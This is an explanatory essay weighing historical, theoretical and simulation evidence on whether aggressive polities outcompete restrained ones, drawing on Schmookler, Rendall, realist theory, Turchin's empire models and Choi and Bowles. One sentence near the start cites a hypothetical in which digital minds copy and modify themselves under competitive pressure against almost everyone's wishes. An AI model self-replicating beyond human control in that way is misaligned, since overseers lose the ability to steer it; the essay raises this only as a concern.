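# Historical evidence on whether expansionist polities outcompeted restrained ones

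## The claim that expansion wins, and how it could be tested

Historians, political scientists and students of cultural evolution have long argued over whether aggressive polities tend to outcompete peaceful ones. A polity is a self-governing political community of any size, from a village or hunting band to an empire. If polities that habitually take land, people or goods from their neighbours do better in the long run than those that hold back, conquest has shaped the world's institutions even where most people did not want it. Otherwise, the empires prominent in history books are a poor guide to what makes a society last.

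The claim has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form, which nobody doubts, is that some expansionist polities displaced restrained neighbours. In 416 BC, during its long war with Sparta, Athens demanded the submission of Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral. The Melians refused, and the Athenians took the city, killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery. Twelve years later Athens itself surrendered to Sparta, so the case proves the weak claim but gives little support to a general law that expansion wins.

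The strong claim is such a law. It holds that selection favours an expansionist orientation over centuries, whatever anyone wants. Selection here means that a trait becomes more common because its carriers last longer, grow larger or attract more imitators than others do. *The Parable of the Tribes* (Schmookler 1984), the classic statement of the claim, imagines a group of tribes living within reach of one another. All but one choose peace, and the exception attacks. It may destroy its neighbours, absorb them and remake them for its own use, or drive them to worse land and take their old home. The neighbours may instead defend themselves successfully, but Schmookler argues that this requires them to become more like the aggressor. In all four cases "the ways of power" spread, so no tribe can opt out by preferring peace.

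Schmookler hedged this claim more than his admirers sometimes do. He allowed that ideas and goods also spread because people like them, and he called selection for power an extremely important force in history, but never the only one. He also conceded that selection for power may not have caused the main trends of social evolution, even if those trends made societies more competitive in power, because many of the same changes serve other ends. The parable has a further gap at the fourth fate. A tribe that copies its enemy's weapons and command structure becomes more powerful but does not necessarily acquire the enemy's appetite for conquest. The parable therefore makes a decent case that military capacity spreads, but a weaker case that the wish to expand spreads with it.

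People who think about the long-term future have taken a renewed interest in this question, because if competition shaped much of the past against the wishes of those who lived through it, it might do so again. Assadi describes this possibility in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* and gives an AI example, in which digital minds copy and modify themselves under competitive pressure until the world moves in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

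### Wanting to expand, being able to, and growing by accident

The meaning of "polity" is fairly settled, but when one polity ends and the next begins is less so. Seshat's *Code book*, the manual for a large database of past societies, applies the term to any political unit that answers to no higher authority, from independent villages through chiefdoms to empires. Seshat's coders prefer to limit a single polity to two or three centuries, so they divide Rome, from its kings to its late emperors, into six successive polities. Anyone measuring how long expansionist polities last will get a different answer if they count Rome as one polity instead of six.

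An expansionist orientation is a lasting disposition, rooted in institutions or beliefs, to take territory, people or resources from others. This is broader than the best-known definition of imperialism, which comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's *The Sociology of Imperialism* (1918). He defined it as a state's "object-less disposition" to expand by force without set limits. The comparison should also include the many expansionist governments that wanted something specific, such as a port, a silver mine or a defensible river, and stopped when they got it.

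A restrained orientation is a lasting disposition to forgo conquest that looks feasible. The feasibility condition distinguishes restraint from weakness, since a small principality between two kingdoms may attack nobody simply because it is small. Neutral states, isolationist states and some trading polities count as restrained if they had opportunities for conquest and did not take them. A restrained state can still have a large army.

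A state's wish to expand is easy to confuse with its capacity to do so, because the two look the same on a map. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, distinguishes between the material traits that make a state influential, such as coal and steel, the institutions that mobilise them, and "volitional" traits, which shape what a state wants. The United States had the material means of a great power by the end of the nineteenth century, but on Rendall's reading it lacked the will to use them fully until the 1940s. Germany and Japan in the 1930s had more will than means. A study which found that rich, populous states absorb poor, small ones would therefore show that capacity is an advantage, but not whether, between two states of equal capacity, the one more eager to expand does better.

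States sometimes expand without their leaders having decided to. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson (2024) collected 258 cases in which a great power took foreign territory by coercion between 1816 and 2014, and tried to identify who ordered each one. In 55 of the 251 cases he could classify (22 percent), soldiers, officials or other agents on the periphery planned and carried out the acquisition without authorisation from the capital. France acquired Tahiti this way in 1842, and Japan acquired Manchuria in 1932.

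Anderson thinks the true share is higher. Governments have reason to hide such episodes, and historians write "Russia acquired" or "Britain annexed" as though a state were one person with one intention, then infer from the acquisition that the state wanted it. His figure is a good reason not to infer a government's wishes from its borders, but it is weaker evidence that expansion happened without any expansionist disposition. The officers who seized Manchuria wanted it badly, and the government in Tokyo kept it. When an army rewards that sort of initiative, the institution is expansionist even if the cabinet did not share that disposition.

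The spread of farming, Assadi's main historical example, is a clearer case of growth without intent. In his account, farmers got more food from the same land, their numbers rose, and over thousands of years they displaced most hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were often sicker and worse fed. This mechanism doesn't require farmers to have been more warlike than the people they displaced, only more numerous when the two groups fought.

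### What selection would require

The conditions biologists give for selection to change a population apply reasonably well to polities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out the version most people start from, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and variants must leave different numbers of offspring. The strong claim therefore requires that polities differ in orientation, that orientation persists or is passed on over generations, and that it affects success.

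Inheritance is harder to establish than variation because polities have no genes, but inheritance does not require them. In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the philosopher Robert Brandon defends a purely statistical definition of heritability, as the degree to which offspring depart from the average in the same direction as their parents, partly because a genetic definition would rule out cultural transmission. Rendall proposes that a state inherits its institutions and its strategic culture from its own past, where strategic culture means its settled beliefs and preferences about dealing with other states. Schumpeter had a similar idea. He thought that warlike habits arose among peoples who had to "become fighters or go under", and that the habits and the ruling classes built around them then outlived the need. But he also expected them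 to die out eventually, and such imperfect inheritance would limit the effect of selection.

Traits also pass between polities. Rendall borrows a distinction between a state's babies, the colonies it founds, and its students, the states that copy it. Students matter more, since he can find only one undisputed case of a great power's colony becoming a great power itself, the United States. Copying also allows a trait to spread even if the state it came from fails. Mass nationalism, for example, helped Napoleon conquer half of Europe, but the Germans learned it from the French and later became more powerful than them.

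An expansionist orientation might not spread even with variation, inheritance and unequal success all in place. The philosopher Samir Okasha, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that success and inheritance have to occur in the same lineages. Suppose the conquerors who build the largest empires lose their taste for war, while the polities that stay warlike for generations remain small. Expansionism could then fail to become more common, even though expansionists would outgrow others on average and orientation would on average persist.

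The hardest requirement to meet is that a polity's orientation must cause the difference in success. Brandon illustrates this with plants. If one strain grows faster than another in the same patch, shades it out and sets more seed, that is selection. If two identical strains scatter at random and one lands mostly on soil full of lead, that strain will set less seed because of the soil, not selection. Differences in states' fortunes have often come from their circumstances in the same way. In 1940 Germany overran Belgium and Norway but left Switzerland and Sweden alone, though all four were small states that had declared themselves neutral. The legal scholar John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, asks whether the Swiss and the Swedes had conducted their foreign policies with so much more skill. Geography more likely explains much of the difference.

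### Sweden, Prussia and the meaning of winning

Success could mean at least four things: survival, growth in territory and population, influence over others (including being imitated by them), and the prosperity of a polity's people. Prosperity is best measured per head, because a conqueror's total wealth rises with every province it takes, whether or not anyone is better off. Much of the disagreement about whether expansion succeeds comes from people using different measures of success, which Rendall illustrates with a pair of countries.

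In the middle of the seventeenth century Sweden was a great power that controlled much of the Baltic coast. It lost that position in the Great Northern War, which ended in 1721 with Russia holding Sweden's eastern Baltic provinces. Prussia, a kingdom only from 1701, became a great power through war and unified Germany under its own leadership in 1871. The German state centred on Prussia twice tried to dominate Europe. The second attempt ended in Germany's partition, and the occupying Allies formally abolished Prussia in February 1947.

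Sweden survived and Prussia did not, but Prussia was far more influential for most of two centuries. Rendall concludes that a state seeking security should copy Sweden and a state seeking influence should copy Prussia. The comparison of size depends on the date chosen, because Prussia was far ahead in 1900 but no longer existed fifty years later. Prosperity doesn't clearly favor either strategy, since Germany was rich as an empire before 1914 and West Germany grew rich again after the empire had gone. Some Germans saw a trade-off. During a crisis over Morocco in 1911, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, complained that without a firmer stand Germany might as well "make money without interference and develop into ninnies".

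The comparison is less clear-cut than Rendall suggests. He credits Sweden with three centuries of relative tranquillity, but Sweden went to war several more times in the eighteenth century, and in 1809 it lost Finland, more than a third of its territory, to Russia. It settled on neutrality only after that, so it came to restraint largely through defeat rather than by choice at the height of its power. Sweden's orientation also changed, as Germany's did after 1945, which is a difficulty for any theory that assumes orientation persists.

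The starting date matters as much as the measure of success. If a test starts in 1660, Sweden counts as expansionist, and its later collapse as a great power is evidence against expansion. If it starts in 1815, Sweden is a restrained state whose survival is evidence for restraint.

### The comparison that would test the claim

Brandon's answer to the problem of the leaded soil is the "common garden" experiment, in which biologists grow different strains under conditions as equal as possible and use statistics to correct for the remaining differences. Researchers can't run such an experiment on polities. The nearest substitute is to compare polities that began with similar populations, wealth, technology, terrain and strength of neighbours but differed in orientation, following each for a century or more and scoring it on all four yardsticks. If the strong claim is right, the expansionists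 should do better on average, and their orientation should become more common.

Whoever classifies the polities has to use evidence that predates the outcome, because hindsight can distort the classification. The Allies justified abolishing Prussia on the ground that it had long been a bearer of German militarism. It may have been, but they reached that judgement after two world wars. If a coder labels states expansionist because they expanded, the finding that expansionist states expand is true by definition. Rendall guards against a related circularity by treating a state's fitness as its propensity to gain influence, whatever it actually gains. Similarly, a fast gazelle is fitter than a slow one even if a lion happens to catch the fast one and the slow one escapes. One lucky conquest therefore proves little, and the test needs many cases.

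Those cases must include states that tried to expand and failed. Rendall compares great-power politics to the high-stakes tables at Monte Carlo, where everyone playing is willing to risk a great deal. This is a fair account of why great powers are risk-takers, but it does not show that taking risks is a good strategy. Testing that would require counting the states that took risks and lost, which are hard to find in the historical record. Anderson left failed expansions out of his statistics because many of them never made it into histories or published documents, and he acknowledges the bias this may introduce.

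Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's research on declining great powers, summarized in International Security's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (2011), comes closer to the right design, though on a small scale. They found eighteen occasions since 1870 when a great power fell at least one place in the ranking by share of economic output and stayed down for five years or more. They selected states for having declined, before looking at how each responded, so the sample includes the failures. As many as fifteen of the eighteen retrenched by cutting military spending, shifting burdens to allies and keeping out of disputes. Six of those fifteen later recovered their old rank, while none of the states that did not retrench recovered theirs.

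This appears to count against the view that holding back is fatal, and MacDonald and Parent argue that competition itself explains it, because more disciplined rivals exploit a state that overreaches. But only three of the eighteen states did not retrench. If the six recoveries had been distributed at random, all three would have missed out more than a quarter of the time. The coding is also uncertain, since on a stricter reading only eleven states retrenched. *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012) contains replies to the study and MacDonald and Parent's response. Retrenchment is also a policy that an expansionist state may adopt for a few years while it recovers its strength. The strong claim is about dispositions that last for centuries, so eighteen episodes since 1870 cannot test it.

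## What theories of selection and of interstate rivalry predict

Schmookler's parable does not specify how strong the pressure towards power must be before it overrides everything else people want. Biologists and anthropologists have since developed a more exact theory, cultural multilevel selection, in which competition within and between groups acts simultaneously on culturally inherited traits. Political scientists have their own theory of selection among states. Neither theory, as its founders framed it, predicts that the most warlike polity wins.

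### How the traits of groups spread

Selection between groups requires lasting differences between them. Human groups rarely have lasting genetic differences, because people move and marry across group boundaries, and a few selfish newcomers can leave enough descendants to outnumber a group's altruists. Differences in customs last longer. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the field, attributes this to conformism (people copy what most of their neighbours do), the copying of prestigious people, and the punishment of those who break shared rules. A migrant who brings new genes into a village may therefore still adopt its customs. Dialects help preserve these differences by showing newcomers whom to imitate. Complex institutions are also hard for outsiders to borrow, because much of the knowledge needed to run them is unspoken.

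Group traits can then spread through replacement, imitation or migration. In replacement, groups with a useful trait grow, split and take over from groups without it. This is usually slow. Imitation is faster but works only if outsiders can see what to copy. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, a study of fishing gangs, gives the example of radios and bookkeeping. A gang that sees antennas on its neighbours' boats can buy radios too. Good bookkeeping is hidden from outsiders, so it might spread only because gangs without it fail.

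Migration enlarges the groups people prefer to live in. When Louis XIV ended the toleration of French Protestants in 1685, Brandenburg-Prussia offered them refuge and gained roughly 20,000 subjects, many of them skilled, without conquest.

A group can replace its neighbours by conquering them, but also by having more children or surviving more droughts. Imitation and migration tend to benefit polities that outsiders admire, whether for their armies or their courts and wages. So even if selection among groups has been strong throughout history, it need not have favoured conquerors.

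### The arithmetic of two levels

The American geneticist George Price devised an equation that separates selection between groups from selection within them. Leaving out changes that occur in copying, its two-level form is:

change in the average trait = (variance between groups × effect on group success) + (variance within groups × effect on individual success)

Variance measures how much the groups, or the individuals inside them, differ. Success means the number of descendants and imitators relative to the average. Suppose the trait is readiness to risk one's life for the group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brave groups do well, with an effect of +1.0, so a group that scores 0.1 above the average leaves 10 percent more successors. Brave individuals do worse than the more cautious people around them, with an effect of −0.2, so someone who scores 0.1 above their own group's average leaves 2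 percent fewer. If the variance is 0.05 between groups and 0.20 within them, the result is:

(0.05 × 1.0) + (0.20 × −0.2) = 0.05 − 0.04 = +0.01

Average bravery rises by 0.01 per generation, even though it costs the brave. Now halve the variance between groups and leave everything else alone:

(0.025 × 1.0) + (0.20 × −0.2) = 0.025 − 0.04 = −0.015

Bravery declines, although it is as useful to groups as before. If migration had made the groups more alike, the variation lost between them would reappear within them, and the decline would be slightly steeper, at −0.02. With these effects, bravery spreads only while the variance between groups is more than a fifth of the variance within them.

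Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, used this result in *Warfare and the Evolution of Social Complexity* to predict that large states should arise where very different peoples meet and fight intensely, as nomadic herders and settled farmers did along the edges of the Eurasian steppe. He found that over 90 percent of the largest historical empires arose in regions he classed as steppe frontiers. He also found that genocide against the people of conquered cities was about ten times as frequent in steppe-frontier wars as in wars between culturally similar groups.

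The match is striking, but besides cultural contrast, steppe frontiers also had horses and open country, which made cavalry effective and distant provinces easier to reach. The location of empires is therefore good evidence that frontiers mattered and weaker evidence that group selection was the reason.

### Cooperation at scale and the appetite for conquest

The Price equation is an accounting identity that applies equally to a taste for conquest, a tax system or a taboo on eating pork. The theory's main prediction comes from an added argument about which traits burden individuals but benefit groups. These include ultrasocial traits, the norms and institutions, such as bureaucracies, that let very large groups cooperate. In *Multilevel Selection II*, Turchin describes the conflict between levels of selection as one between kings and dukes. A duke would rather keep his province's taxes than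 send them to the capital, so selection within a kingdom favours secession. But large polities are stronger than small ones, other things being equal, so competition between kingdoms favours those that stay united.

This prediction concerns the capacity to act together, which a polity could use to conquer, deter attack or dig canals. Peter Richerson, one of the theory's founders, commented on Turchin's *Can Math Explain History* that he thought the creative part of social evolution lay as much in peacemaking as in warfare, since peacemakers devised the institutions that widened the area of peace. An empire of fifty million people has to stop its provinces from fighting each other, whatever it does abroad.

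Selection between groups can favour restraint, at least in how people use resources. In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) simulated agents who harvest a renewable resource, fight over land and copy more successful neighbours. When each agent drew on its own small area, competition between groups favoured restrained harvesting in 96 percent of time intervals in the first half of a run, while competition within groups favoured it in only 12 percent. The between-group effect was stronger, and restrained harvesters took over. In runs where all agents shared a single global stock, selection at both levels mostly worked against restraint, and every population died out.

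In the same runs, the prevailing border policy among the restrained harvesters was to attack neighbours who carried a different group marker and spare those who shared their own. War between polities resembles the global stock in that its harm falls on a whole system of states, and history has never contained many separate systems for selection to act on. The model therefore gives reason to expect group selection to restrain people within a polity, but little reason to expect it to restrain polities towards each other.

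### Objections to cultural group selection

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues that group selection isn't needed to explain cooperation, because modest punishment of free riders can produce a great deal of it without competition between groups. Defenders of group selection reply that punishment can stabilise almost any custom, including harmful ones, so something else must explain why groups so often end up with useful ones. Critics answer that punishment has this effect only if people also punish those who fail to punish, which they doubt real people do. The dispute matters a great deal for the origins of human cooperation but less for rivalry between polities, because a well-organised state could outcompete a badly organised one regardless of how its organisation arose.

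A more damaging objection here is that groups compete mostly with their neighbours, which tend to be similar, so cooperative groups often face each other and lose much of their advantage. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes this "cancellation effect" at the level of groups, which makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though still possible. The objection applies well to polities, since most have fought mainly with their neighbours. Turchin's frontiers partly answer it, because neighbours differ most there.

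A further difficulty is that there have been only a handful of great powers at any one time, and selection is weak in small populations, where luck can easily outweigh a modest advantage. The best answer to this is imitation, which can spread a trait in a few years without any state having to die. But *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* points out that traits can also spread through social learning like a virus, whether they help or harm those who carry them. A fashion for battleships or colonies could spread among the great powers this way without making any of them safer or richer.

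### Waltz's market of states

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states with firms in a market. Rendall traces the comparison to economists of the early 1950s, who were trying to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit after evidence showed that managers rarely make the necessary calculations. One of them, Stephen Enke, observed that the flies inside a warm house on a cold night are no cleverer than the flies dying outside. Profitable firms could likewise come to dominate a market without understanding why they were profitable.

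Waltz applied this to states, which have no world government to protect them. States that put expedience before ideology, limit their dependence on others and avoid deals that benefit their partners more than themselves should tend to last. The rest should lose ground or copy the successful. The theory predicts that caution and self-reliance help states survive, but not that conquest generally does.

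Most of Waltz's successors in the realist school dropped the selection argument and assumed that states pursue security, but they disagreed about whether expansion provides it. Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, think it often does, because a state is safest when it dominates its own region. Conquered land can serve as a buffer and, especially in agricultural societies, as a source of wealth and soldiers. Defensive realists such as Jack Snyder expect aggression to backfire by provoking balancing, in which other states form coalitions against one that threatens to dominate.

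The major failed bids for hegemony appear to support defensive realism. Revolutionary and Napoleonic France beat five coalitions in a row, but a sixth took Paris in 1814. Germany lost two world wars to coalitions that included states it had chosen to attack. Japan went to war with the United States while its army was still tied down in China, and lost its empire within four years. Mearsheimer replies that even Hitler's and Japan's gambles were reasonable when they were made, given how secure a regional hegemon would be, and he regards the United States as having achieved hegemony in its own region.

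Rendall calls the claim about Hitler preposterous, and it is hard to see how invading the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated made Germans safer. Rendall also suggests that the two schools may describe different periods of the same process. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilise in the 1930s and made them more influential for a decade, but then united their enemies against them.

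### How often balancing works

If balancing were reliable, the strong claim would be hard to defend, since every successful expansionist would eventually meet a coalition too large to beat. Evidence from Europe gives this idea some support. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that coalitions against a would-be hegemon were frequent in Europe. Their earlier *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007) found that great powers balanced against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not against leading land powers that were weaker.

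By contrast, as naval and commercial power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller, and states more often allied with it. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers wanting markets more than they want other great powers' territory, which suggests that a state's aims affect how others treat it. But preferring markets didn't make sea powers restrained. Britain took enormous territories in Asia and Africa while leaving France's borders largely alone, and the peoples it conquered were not part of the European alliance system.

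Outside modern Europe, balancing has a poorer record. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) draws on eight case studies, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China's Warring States, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), the companion volume that sets out these cases, reports that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". The volume counts a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily, even if some neighbours remained free.

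They also asked whether states had at least tried to balance, since a theory could be right about what states attempt and still fail to predict the result. Their account returns to several obstacles to balancing. Each threatened state hopes that another will take on the burden of resistance. States are often unsure which rival is the real danger, and weakening the old hegemon may clear the way for a new one. A rising power can buy off its enemies one at a time, or bribe officials inside a city to open the gates. When a state tries to strengthen itself, its own elites may resist because reform threatens their privileges.

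Europe may have escaped the usual outcome partly because new powers kept joining from its edges, especially Russia and the United States. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded that they give strong reasons to reject the view that balance is the normal condition of international politics, though a weaker version of the theory might survive.

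The frequency of hegemony doesn't show that states gain by seeking it, because each hegemony has only one winner and the losers may have wanted to dominate just as much. In the last phase of China's Warring States period, Qin conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC, and several of those rivals had been conquerors themselves. A state picked at random from the seven had a one in seven chance of winning and otherwise lost its independence. Qin's dynasty then collapsed within about fifteen years. The eight cases are good evidence against the view that balancing dooms expansionists, but they don't show that a more expansionist state had better prospects than a more restrained one of the same strength.

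Hegemony doesn't have to come from constant conquest. Kaufman and colleagues include Ming China's suzerainty over Korea and Vietnam, and they take seriously the idea that an international hierarchy can be stable because its members accept it. A state's high rank in such a system isn't by itself evidence that it sought to expand, so the system shouldn't be counted as a victory for expansion.

### Rendall on why great powers are reckless

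Rendall accepts Waltz's selection logic but thinks Waltz misjudged what competition selects for. States can survive with many different policies, as Norway, Niger and North Korea do. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition, as Sweden did, and still outlasted stronger states. But becoming a great power and remaining one is difficult. States that do so tend to behave as if they were maximising their influence, even if their leaders believe they are serving God or defending themselves.

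This leads Rendall to define a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. He justifies this by comparing states to shops. More states resemble Romania than Russia, just as corner shops outnumber Walmarts, but giant firms shape the market. By this definition, a trait can be rare among states and dangerous to those that have it, yet still dominate world politics. Rendall's argument therefore supports the strong claim when success is measured by influence, but he concedes much of the case against it when the measure is survival.

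Rendall then adds a second level of selection, inside states, where politicians compete for office. For much of the nineteenth century, selection at the two levels pushed in opposite directions on nationalism. Napoleon had shown how much stronger nationalism could make a state, but Europe's monarchs feared it as a threat to their thrones and sidelined politicians who promoted it. Once governments learned to use national feeling, nationalism helped states gain influence abroad and helped politicians advance at home. Rendall links this change to the rivalry that ended in two world wars.

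Rendall argues that democracy has shifted the balance the other way. Most people care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, and voters fund wars and die in them. They therefore tend to reward cautious politicians, except when the enemy is weak or the war seems necessary for security. In his view, states usually resist an aggressor, even when joining it might bring them more influence, because leaders who gamble with their citizens' safety risk losing office.

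Cautious democracies should in theory lose influence to bolder rivals. To explain why they have not, Rendall compares them to firms that their workers own and manage. Such firms appear to put more weight on keeping jobs than on maximising profit, yet they often last for decades against conventional competitors, probably partly because workers with a stake in the business need less supervision and share information more readily. Western democracies had a similar advantage in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union competed harder but from a smaller economic base. If this is right, restraint can survive competition when it accompanies something that makes a society more productive, and democracies' success would be weak evidence on whether restraint itself was an advantage.

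Treating fitness as a propensity keeps this argument from being circular in principle, but Rendall supports it with illustrations rather than a systematic test. His examples are mostly states that rose. He says that the United States would not hold its present position without an expansionist strategic culture. That may be true, but the causation could also run the other way, since a country with the world's largest economy and navy may develop expansionist ambitions as a result.

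His account of the United States raises a further difficulty. It is a democracy, so its voters should favour caution, but he also cites its interventions abroad as typical great-power behaviour. He can explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq by saying that Iraq was weak and that the US government presented the war as a matter of security. Almost any war a strong democracy chooses to start would fit that description, so it is hard to say which American war would have counted against the theory.

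## Computer simulations compared with maps of past empires

Turchin's argument about steppe frontiers rested on a count of where large empires arose. A stricter test is to turn the argument into rules, run them on a map, and check whether simulated empires appear where and when real ones did. Several researchers have done this for the Old World between roughly 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. Their simulations reproduce the locations of large states well, but most cannot show whether aggressive polities did better than restrained ones.

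### The rules of the 2013 model

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, divided Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres on a side. Every square with farming starts as an independent polity, and its community can have or lack each of several ultrasocial traits. Because these traits are a burden to the communities that have them, they are lost much more readily than they are gained, and without war they would stay rare.

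In every two-year step, each square on a border gets one chance to attack in a randomly chosen direction. The attacker's power is:

power = 1 + β × (average number of ultrasocial traits per square) × (number of squares)

The constant β sets how much the traits count. The defender's power follows the same formula, with a bonus for high ground. A polity with no ultrasocial traits has a power of 1 however large it is, so size helps only a polity that can organise itself. If the attacker is weaker, the attack fails. Otherwise its chance of success is:

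(attacker's power − defender's power) / (attacker's power + defender's power)

If β is 1, a polity of 12 squares with an average of 3 traits has a power of 37, and a neighbour of 6 squares with an average of 2 traits has a power of 13. On flat land, the larger polity wins 24/50, or 48 percent, of its attacks on the smaller one, and the smaller polity cannot win any attacks on the larger one.

The victor annexes the square it attacked and may also impose its culture there, replacing the loser's list of traits with its own. Turchin and colleagues call this ethnocide, a term that here covers religious conversion and the replacement of educated elites as well as massacre and expulsion. Ethnocide is less likely in mountains and more likely when the attacker has more military technology, such as chariots, mounted archery and heavy cavalry. These technologies start in the squares beside the steppe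 and spread from neighbour to neighbour. In this model, they make a victory more likely to wipe out the loser's institutions but don't help anyone win battles.

Polities can also break up into individual squares, a risk that rises with size and falls with the number of ultrasocial traits. Large states therefore last only where war has already spread the institutions that hold them together.

### How well the simulated empires matched

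To test the model, Turchin and colleagues used historical atlases to map every polity larger than about 100,000 square kilometres at hundred-year intervals. They then calculated each square's imperial density, meaning how often it lay inside a large state, for each of three 1,000-year eras. The 2,647 farming squares gave 7,941 data points. The average of 20 simulation runs explained 65 percent of the variance in imperial density across places and eras. In the simulations, as in history, large states appeared early in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China, and later in western Europe, northern India and southern China.

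The researchers then switched off parts of the model. It explained 48 percent of the variance without the effects of high ground, 16 percent when military technology had no effect on ethnocide, and 17 percent when the technology started in random places instead of beside the steppe.

In the version of the model whose result fell to 16 percent, polities still fight and conquer all the time, but a conquest is no more destructive of the loser's culture near the steppe than far from it. The fall therefore shows that the model depends on the steppe to put empires in the right places. It does not show how a warlike world differs from a peaceful one. A simpler statistical analysis in the same study, with no simulated wars, predicted 42 percent of the variance from distance to the steppe, the length of time a place had been farmed, and elevation. The two methods differ too much for an exact comparison,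 but a good part of the model's success probably comes from including the steppe's location.

A reader of Turchin's blog noticed that once a region in the simulation came under a large state, it tended to stay under large states, whereas medieval Germany, Poland and Kievan Rus broke into small principalities. Turchin agreed. He thinks the heartlands of collapsed empires resist new state-building, an effect the model leaves out. He blamed the poor match in Iran on the atlases, which colour uninhabited desert as Persian territory.

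### The replication

Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, rewrote the program from scratch and obtained a similar fit. They also tried a version in which polities prefer weak targets, choosing each neighbour with a probability inversely proportional to its power. The table gives the share of variance each version explained.

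| Era | Original model | Replication | Weak targets preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–500 BCE | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 500 BCE–500 CE | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 500–1500 CE | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

Madge and colleagues' replication differed from the original study by changing two of the published parameter values and including deserts, where the model never places a state, in the comparison. They also found that the original program did not match its description in the 2013 paper. The paper describes military technology as spreading independently of war, but in the code it spreads only in the direction of an attempted attack.

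The simulation does not fit as well at the level of individual states. Madge and colleagues looked for simulated counterparts to the states that held the territory of the Roman Empire, but size, shape and lifetime all varied too much between runs for a useful comparison. Most polities in a run are tiny at any moment because each has at least a 5 percent chance of dissolving in every two-year step. Even if nobody conquered it, a polity would have less than an 8 percent chance of lasting a century. The high imperial density in the simulated Mediterranean therefore comes from adding up many short-lived states, which need not resemble Rome.

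When simulated polities preferred weak targets, their attacks succeeded so often that large states soon filled the available farmland, including parts of sub-Saharan Africa that had few large states in reality. The starting location of military technology then made almost no difference. This is a problem for the original model, since real rulers presumably did prefer weak targets. But Turchin and colleagues had chosen their parameters to suit random attacks, and a version with different settings, perhaps with more fragile large states, might match the historical record better.

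### Why these runs do not test an appetite for conquest

Neither version can show whether an expansionist orientation gives a polity an advantage, because all the polities in a run follow the same attack rule. How often a polity attacks depends on the length of its border and on a probability of war that is the same for all. No community inherits a readiness to attack, so that readiness cannot become more or less common. Polities do differ in size and in ultrasocial traits, but these are parts of their capacity, not their readiness to attack. The weak-target version makes every polity a more effective attacker, so comparing the two versions does not show how two kinds of state would fare in the same world.

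Even if polities had different levels of aggression, the model would not be a fair test, because attackers lose nothing when an attack fails, conquest is the only way to gain territory, and threatened neighbours never form coalitions. A polity that never attacked could only stay the same size or shrink. These rules would almost guarantee an advantage to aggressive polities, limited mainly by the tendency of large polities to fall apart.

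### A simulation in which hostility can spread or fail

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) treated hostility to outsiders as a trait that could spread or die out. They simulated bands of foragers in which each person inherits two traits. The first makes a person either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. The second determines whether they are altruistic, meaning that they help their group at a personal sacrifice. Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant people are friendly to outsiders and non-altruists are unwilling to risk death for others.

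Their supplement, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, describes the simulation, which starts with 20 groups of 26 people, all tolerant and non-altruistic. In each generation, every group meets another. The chance of a hostile meeting is 1 minus the product of the proportions of tolerant people in the two groups, so two groups that are each 90 percent tolerant have a 19 percent chance of a hostile meeting. In a peaceful meeting, tolerant people gain from exchange.

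The probability that a hostile meeting leads to war is the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. The group with more fighters either wins or draws. In the standard runs, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die in any war, and the more lopsided the war, the more people the defeated group loses. The winners' children then replace the dead.

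A fighter risks death, gives up resources for the public good and misses out on trade. Choi and Bowles calculated that these losses easily outweigh the fighter's own share of a victory. Like bravery in the earlier example, fighting can still spread, because groups with many fighters tend to defeat and partly replace groups with few.

Over 50,000 generations, the population spent most of its time near one of two stable states. In one, parochial people and altruists each made up about 15 percent of the population, 4 percent of people were both, and 24 percent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the other, both traits stood at about 85 percent, two-thirds of people were fighters, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Wars were most frequent between these states, when 40 to 70 percent of people were fighters, because groups were then more often unevenly matched.

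In Schmookler's parable, one aggressive tribe is enough to end peace, but in the simulations a few hostile people among tolerant ones usually lose out, and peace can last a long time. Chance events occasionally push the population past a tipping point, after which it can become warlike within 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. It can also return to peace. Larger groups and more migration make fighters rarer by making groups more alike, as the Price equation predicts.

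The warlike state in the simulation does not depend on an implausibly high death rate. War killed 3.6 percent of the simulated population in each generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles took from archaeological and ethnographic estimates. They cautioned that they had shown only that genes for hostility could have evolved together with altruism, not that such genes exist. They also said that any inference about people today would require a model of cultural learning, because upbringing and teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

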